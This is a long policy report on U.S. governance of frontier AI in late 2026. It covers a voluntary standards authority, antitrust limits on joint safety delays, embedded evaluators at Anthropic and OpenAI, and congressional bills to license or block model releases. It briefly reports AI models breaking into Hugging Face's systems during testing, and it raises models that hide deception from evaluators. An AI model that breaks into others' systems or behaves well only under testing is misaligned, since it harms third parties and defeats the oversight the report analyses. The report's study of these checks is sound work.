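| Step | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
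|---|---|---|
| Joining | Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join | Voluntary |
| Making rules | FINRA drafts them, and the SEC must approve the important ones after public comment | The body sets standards without government approval |
| Checking compliance | FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand records | Auditors certified by the body |
| Punishing a breach | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not announced |
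| Appealing | FINRA's own appeal panel, then the SEC, then a federal court | No government body to appeal to |
| Paying for it | Members' fees and fines | Probably the companies |
| Supervising the body | The SEC inspects FINRA and can discipline it | Nobody in government |

The largest difference from FINRA is that an AI company that disliked a ruling by the new authority could give up its membership and release its model the next day. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, so it has to take an adverse ruling seriously. Austin argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC backs it, and that Congress is unlikely to provide an equivalent for AI.

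Private standards can become hard to ignore even when no law requires them. American shops and insurers have long expected electrical goods to carry a mark from a testing organisation such as UL, which began in the 1890s with support from insurance companies. Banks, hospitals and insurers could likewise refuse to deal with AI developers that lacked the authority's approval, which would put pressure on developers that wanted their business. This would have little effect on free open-weight models or models that developers used only internally.

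FINRA is also an imperfect precedent for checking models before release. It decides who may work as a broker and punishes misconduct, but it doesn't generally approve investments before firms sell them. It can also miss serious problems, even though the SEC supervises it. FINRA's 2009 review found that its staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud several years before it collapsed, and had failed to pursue them properly. An AI standards body would have less authority than FINRA and a harder technical task.

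### Antitrust law and joint delays

According to Austin, AI companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others, including most technical standards, by weighing their effects on competition.

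Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a finished model that fails the same test for biological risk. Each is free to decide separately to wait, even if it expects the others to do the same. They can probably also agree on how to run the test and publish the results. But if they agree not to launch before March, customers lose the choice between rivals for several months, and each company avoids losing business to the others. A court might see this as competitors agreeing to limit what they sell.

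The AI companies would say they had acted for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court ruled that competitors could not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and that they should take that argument to Congress. AI companies could argue that their case is different because they would still compete on price and on every model that passed the test. Their position would be easier to defend if an independent body applied the test and each company then decided for itself whether to release or wait.

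Brokers have less to fear from antitrust law because courts have often ruled that it does not apply to a self-regulatory body's decisions when the SEC has the power to review them. The planned authority would not have this protection because its founders went ahead without a federal supervisor, which would have been the simplest answer to the antitrust problem.

The accord may partly replace it. In the accord, which Trump also signed, the companies agreed to hold regular meetings on safety standards. Austin calls this "a soft antitrust waiver". Trump's officials would be embarrassed to prosecute the companies for attending. But a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing an accord. A later administration could take a different view, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue without federal permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business already face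 a suit accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development.

In 2020 federal officials gave medical suppliers better protection than this. They used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry in an emergency, to give the suppliers an antitrust defence for coordinating deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic. To qualify, the suppliers had to work under federal supervision. Congress could write a similar exemption for AI safety, limited to particular dangers and open to review, but the accord does not include one.

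### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The administration has also made it riskier for companies to slow down together. In September Trump threatened them with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. By then the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, had quietly begun an inquiry into how AI might be harming consumers. Austin reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson attended the signing of the accord and revealed the next morning that the agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force.

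The inquiry could supply what the accord lacks, because the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and an auditor working under the accord cannot. The incidents of 2026 also gave the FTC good reason to investigate. The inquiry concerns harm to consumers, and nothing published so far shows that the FTC plans to bring an antitrust case over safety meetings.

But the companies have reason to wonder which conduct would get them into trouble. The FTC can bring a consumer protection case if it thinks a company has been careless, or an antitrust case if it thinks the companies have together been too cautious. One FTC official explained the agency's attitude by saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." Austin worries that officials can approve the self-regulation they like and reserve the threat of antitrust enforcement for any coordination that slows development.

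That uncertainty probably affects the most useful rules most. Nobody is likely to prosecute companies for sharing a better way to detect jailbreaks. A rule that no member may release a model until it has fixed a dangerous flaw could delay a launch by months, so it has the most effect on safety and is the most likely to attract a lawsuit. The founders of the new authority therefore have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to make its standards advisory.

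However, antitrust law does not explain all of the companies' reluctance. It has never prevented a company from waiting on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the accord and Anthropic did with its next models in November.

### Smaller rivals

Even if the government allowed the companies to cooperate, other developers might suffer. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, The Straits Times reports, objected to who writes the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect.

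Standards can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. If testing a new model costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the tests, while one with $50 million spends 10%. The standards body's founders might also design tests around their own products. For example, they could require developers to be able to switch off a model after release. That is a sensible precaution for a closed model, but developers can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

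Companies have captured standards bodies before. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wiring, recruited people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit in buildings. The proposal narrowly failed. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies from antitrust law. An AI developer shut out by rigged standards might therefore have a remedy, though in the conduit case the ruling came eight years after the vote.

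Gomez has an interest of his own, because Cohere might have more work to do than its rivals to meet a common standard. It scored lowest of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks SaferAI compared. His argument is also weaker if the rules apply only to frontier models. A company that can afford to train one can usually afford to test it, and small developers with far less capable models would not be covered. State laws on frontier models already exempt smaller companies from most of their requirements.

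The founders could answer much of the criticism in how they set up the authority. FINRA has more board members from outside the industry than from within it. The AI body could do the same, reserve some of the remaining seats for smaller developers, charge fees in proportion to revenue and let a company appeal to someone its competitors don't employ. It would be a bad sign if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept control of both the standards and the certification of auditors, because they would be choosing the people who judge them and their rivals.

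### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. They can do part of a standards body's job without any agreement between competitors. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

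| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Six people with access like that of employees | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Who pays | METR's policy has been to refuse payment from developers for evaluations | Terms do not appear to be public |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
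| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Power to delay a release | None announced | None announced |

METR seems to have better terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Evaluators with broad access can follow up something unexpected, such as a warning in a staff discussion that nobody thought to show them, whereas an agreed scope might exclude it. OpenAI's advantage is that it uses four different organisations, which together are less likely than one to miss a problem. For example, Goodfire might notice signs of deception inside a model that behaves well in METR's tests. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

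The difference over publication could matter most just before a launch. If an outside assessor at OpenAI found a serious flaw a week before a release and agreed to wait two weeks before publishing, customers would be using the model for about a week before they could read about the flaw. OpenAI can only ask for the delay, but an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to agree. Some delays are justified because a report on an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. A fixed limit, after which the assessor could publish everything except the technical details, would address that concern without leaving the date to negotiation.

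Money creates a similar pressure. METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but it refuses fees, so it does not lose income by publishing a harsh report. It still depends on the developers for access. Goodfire sells its services, and Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was among its investors in 2025. The investment does not necessarily bias Goodfire's work at OpenAI, but readers of its reports should know about it.

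METR's presence at both companies is useful because it can apply the same standards to each. But a few dozen people at a small nonprofit could also learn the secrets of two competitors. If they let information about one company's launch plans reach the other, they could create the antitrust problem that embedded evaluation otherwise avoids. Evaluators therefore also benefit from some redaction.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both have daily access, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR has no such authority. Even bank supervisors sometimes use theirs too slowly. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

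At an AI company, someone other than the evaluators has to act on their findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so it could delay one over a bad finding if the evaluators could report to it directly. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report but has no stated power to stop a launch, so METR would have to persuade the company's executives or its board. If they refused, METR could publish its objection, and customers, investors and officials might respond. That is a stronger check than an anonymous complaint to a newspaper, because METR would have first-hand knowledge of the evidence and Anthropic could not suppress the report.

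Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn had been its technical contact for METR. The November agreements partly meet the researchers' request for embedded evaluators, but they will be less useful if staff still fear losing their jobs for telling an evaluator too much.

As of early December 2026, neither group of embedded evaluators appears to have published findings from this work, and there is no public case of either delaying a release.

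## Proposals to let government block a release

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report a danger but cannot stop a launch. Three proposals in Congress would let the Commerce Department do so: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three members of the House. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider these the only serious frontier AI bills under discussion in early December 2026.

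Under a licensing law, a company must persuade officials that a model is safe enough before it may release it. Under an emergency power, the company may release the model unless officials stop it, and to do that they have to show that it is dangerous. The difference matters while tests of frontier models give unclear answers, as Anthropic's did in February 2026, because a model that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous would stay off the market under a licensing law but could be released under an emergency power.

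### The three bills

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
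| Before a release | No binding federal safety standard | Company needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds the danger unacceptable |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Stage in early December | Revised bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |

Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and three other members, according to LegiScan. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of her revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

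*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the July version of the bill, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework and commission a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department that would have access to unredacted records at any time.

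The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors could easily disagree, because they might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, with no agreed way to measure either.

If the assessor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The procedure is the most detailed part of the bill:

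- The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
- A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
- Every order must state its basis and what the company has to do to get it lifted. Congress receives a copy.
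- The company can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court.
- Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

The summary defines the danger in much the same terms as the state laws, with the same threshold of $1 billion in damage. It does not specify how strong the secretary's evidence must be.

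The Fable 5 order of June 2026 would probably have failed this test. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak exposed only capabilities that weaker models already had, which falls far short of a billion dollars of damage. The company would also have been able to appeal to someone other than Howard Lutnick.

The fines are also larger than those in the states. In the earlier example, a company avoids losing about $115 million in sales by releasing a model six weeks before its safeguard is ready. For breaking its framework, it could owe $1 million a day, or $42 million in total. If it released the model in defiance of an emergency order, it could owe $420 million. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, called the July version "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". That seems right, because most of the duties concern disclosure and the power to block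 is for emergencies.

The July version would also have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The revised bill and the other two would not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

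**MONITOR.** Schiff's bill is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does informally, as it did with GPT-5.6. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement on 3 December. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued for a milder measure in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, which praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law to require them everywhere. Senators had also proposed licensing in the previous Congress, when a group including Angus King and Maggie Hassan called for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department in the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*.

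The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because it would have government staff test models before companies use them internally as well as before release. It would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the development work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

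Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into in July, is one such third party. The rule would cover break-ins that the hacking laws probably miss, but a company still could not pay more than it is worth.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process, civil penalties and an emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not explain how a company could appeal. The secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. That is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview.

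### The bill stopped on 29 September

On the day six executives signed the White House accord, one senator's objection blocked quick passage of a bill for mandatory review of AI models. The Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote only if no senator objects. A bill can still pass after an objection, but its sponsors then need time on the Senate floor, which only the majority leader can realistically give them.

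The bill was probably the one by Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. Two weeks earlier, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. An earlier version of their proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would have set up a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to take part before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day, but they would not have had to pass the tests. If the 2026 bill worked the same way, the government could have learned that a model was dangerous but would have gained no new power to block its release.

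Other members of Congress proposed narrower or more drastic measures. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy planned his own version of the bill, that Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, and that senators expected none of the bills to advance.

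### Prospects in Congress

That expectation has been accurate so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

The proposals may have a better chance from January, when Democrats, who wrote most of them, take control of Congress. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who said in May that he did not want a "blocker", can veto it. The SAFE AI Act is the most likely starting point for a compromise because it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. A compromise would probably narrow its powers, which are the broadest of the three.

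The administration is also adding requirements. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, a deadline the accord lacked. If the companies comply, opponents of a law could argue that the voluntary system works. Supporters will reply that the auditors have no power to block a release.

### What the companies ask for

| Company | Its proposal | Who would clear a release |
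|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | The company, unless a government agency blocks it |
| OpenAI | A stronger CAISI | Left open |
| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision | The company, by certifying its own compliance |
| Microsoft | Licensing | The licensing authority |
| Meta | No review before release | The company |

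Anthropic's public position is close to the SAFE AI Act, but in October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. A law can have that effect if it creates one narrow way to halt a model and rules out the others. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking Congress to make every frontier developer slow down. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have thought in October that a weak bill was all it could get. Lawmakers would do well to read the bills a company drafts as well as its chief executive's essays.

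*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's June critique of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, mainly objects that CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. OpenAI would therefore face a real check only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every frontier release.

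Google's plan has a similar weakness, because a company that certifies itself is unlikely to find that it has failed. Government supervision would help if the supervisor could inspect the evidence and punish false certification. Microsoft is unusual in asking for the strictest rule while depending heavily on other companies' models. Meta's objection protects its freedom to publish model weights.

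### One model's application for a licence

To see how licensing would work in practice, suppose a company is training a closed model that it wants to sell in the autumn. The terms in this example are invented, because Congress and the regulator would make the important choices.

The company notifies the regulator when training passes a threshold of computing power. In June, when the model is finished, the company applies for a licence. It submits its own test results, a description of its safeguards, and versions of the model with and without them. The regulator has 60 days to decide.

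An independent verification organisation spends the first month testing the model. It finds that without safeguards the model could give a biology student substantial help with a dangerous virus. With the safeguards on, its testers get partial help twice in several hundred hours. The company replies that its account monitoring would have caught both attempts, but the verifier thinks it would have caught one.

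The regulator now has to decide whether that is good enough, which no test can settle. It could refuse the licence, grant it and accept the risk, or attach conditions, as it does in this example. The company may offer the model through its own interface, but it must check the identity of users who want advanced biology, report serious jailbreaks within 72 hours and keep the weights to itself. The regulator publishes its reasons, with the dangerous details removed. The company starts selling the model and appeals against the identity checks, first to a panel of technical experts and then to a court.

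Drug approval works in a similar way. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular uses, attaches conditions and can withdraw its approval later. The comparison fails at testing, because a drug company can give its product to a few thousand patients and count the side effects, but nobody can run a trial of whether a model leads to a pandemic. An AI regulator would have to rely on indirect measures of the harm, such as how well testers do on harmless laboratory tasks.

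Models also change much more often than drugs. A company that needed a new licence for every adjustment could not fix a jailbreak quickly, but if no adjustment needed one, the company could get a cautious version licensed and loosen the filters a week later. The July FRONTIER Act left the regulator to define which modifications count as substantial, and a licensing law would need that definition even more.

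Congress would also have to decide what happens if the 60 days pass without an answer. If the licence were granted automatically, an overworked regulator would approve models it had not understood, but if the application failed, the regulator could block a release by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise might be to permit a limited release automatically and give the regulator a short extension before the model becomes public.

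### Cost, skill and political abuse

David Sacks argues that the fixed costs of regulation favour the largest firms. Testing fees are a minor burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model, and the July FRONTIER Act exempts developers below its spending thresholds from audits. Delay is a more serious cost. A model that earns $1 billion a year loses about $164 million in sales over 60 days. Google has income from its other businesses while it waits, but a start-up with one model and six months of cash may not survive a slow review. A firm deadline would help the start-up much more than lower fees.

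A deadline is only useful if the regulator can meet it. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year, and each needs 20 specialists for six weeks. The regulator and its verifiers would then need about 80 specialists working full time on reviews. This would be expensive but possible. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and approval times fell by roughly half in the following years as the agency hired more reviewers.

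A skilled and well-funded regulator may still fail to write clear rules. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents must be reported.

Leaving the testing to private verifiers would reduce the regulator's work but bring back the problem of who pays them. In a comparable arrangement, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing withheld important information about its flight control software. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but they would still want the developer to hire them again. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act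 would not have that incentive, but they would require a larger agency.

The power to block a release could also be abused for political ends. All three bills give it to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5 and whose secretary the president can fire at will. An independent commission would be less exposed to political pressure, though since 2025 the Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss members of several such commissions.

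Supporters of a law can reply that officials can already withdraw a model, and that they use this power without published criteria or a practical way to appeal. This reply holds only if the new law also limits officials' existing powers. The July FRONTIER Act tried to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a secretary could still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage, and use export controls as before.

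Licensing is easier to abuse than an emergency power. The July bill would require the secretary to act to stop a model, give reasons and defend them. Under a licensing law, an official who disliked a company could delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information. Officials could also use licensing to control what a model may say, and China's filing rules show how extensive that control can be. Congress could reduce this risk by listing the permitted grounds for refusing a license and excluding the opinions a model expresses.

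### China and open weights

Opponents of licensing also fear that the United States would lose its lead over China. A review before release delays customers' access to a model, but the company's researchers can keep using it to build the next one. Chinese developers also have to wait for official approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. A 60-day licensing review would therefore cause American companies to lose some sales abroad, but much less of their technical lead.

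The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would delay internal use and let CAISI limit the pace of development. Those measures would do more for safety but use up more of the lead. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on the size of the lead. By one estimate, the best open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. It also depends on whether the United States could persuade China to accept similar limits, and neither government has agreed to any.

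Open weights limit any veto more than anything else does, because no order can recall the copies once a model is published. For American open models, this is an argument for licensing, and a regulator could ask for stronger evidence before allowing publication.

No American procedure works well for foreign models. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host an unlicensed Chinese model, and large businesses would probably obey. But someone planning a cyberattack would download the model and run it on rented or stolen machines. If the U.S. government refused to license an American model and a Chinese developer published one with the same dangerous ability six months later, the refusal would have delayed the release of that ability by only six months.

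Six months can still be very useful. Project Glasswing was an attempt to use such an interval to repair software before attackers caught up. But the regulator would have to put the time to use, and it would need a rule for when the interval ends. Any rule would probably have at least one of two problems. If the regulator licensed an ability once anyone could download it elsewhere, on the ground that one more model adds little danger, American policy would depend on the least careful developer in the world. If it kept refusing, honest American users would be the main people without the ability.

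### Free speech

American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that a censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must promptly make the final decision. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the rules restrained speech, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the courts settled the question.

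A developer of open weights could make a similar argument. The government would reply that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay, since people use them to run a model and cannot read them. The developer's argument is weaker for a closed model, where the developer sells a service and publishes only the model's answers.

No court has decided whether requiring a licence for a frontier model would be constitutional. The July FRONTIER Act would probably be easier to defend than a licensing law, because it sets short time limits, puts the burden of proof on the secretary and allows recourse to a court, features that resemble what the Supreme Court required in 1965. A licensing law that set no deadline and made the company prove its model safe would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

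### Internal use

A licence for release does not cover models that a company has not released, and the July break-ins came from models that were being tested. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that models need more examination before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, the groups also asked for binding government standards and independent audits.

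The July FRONTIER Act covers internal use in an emergency, and the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use begins. The testing rule would be hard to write because staff have to run a model to test it. The law would need to separate testing from use, perhaps based on whether the model can reach the internet, change the company's code or help train its successor. Evaluators stationed inside the company could see when testing became use, unlike an agency that waited for an application.

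A limit on the growth of capabilities would be even harder to enforce, because researchers do not agree on how to measure capability. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check, but they do not stop a company from improving a model with better methods. Anthropic's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is cruder, but an inspector with access to the company's records can verify it.

### Direct public participation

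All of these proposals would move decisions from executives to officials and experts. Some people want the public to take part directly, and a few companies have experimented with this. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. Participants in both exercises had a say in how a model should behave but not in whether to release it, and the companies were free to ignore the results.

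A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and then make recommendations, could advise on how much risk is acceptable in return for what benefit. The regulator in the licensing example could not answer that question with a test. Congress could require the regulator to adopt the assembly's recommendation or explain publicly why it had not. An assembly could not sensibly review each model, because the evidence is technical and partly secret and the decision has to come within weeks. Public comment on proposed rules is more common, and the July FRONTIER Act includes it. Companies with large legal departments usually make the most use of such consultations, so a regulator that wanted other views would have to seek them out.
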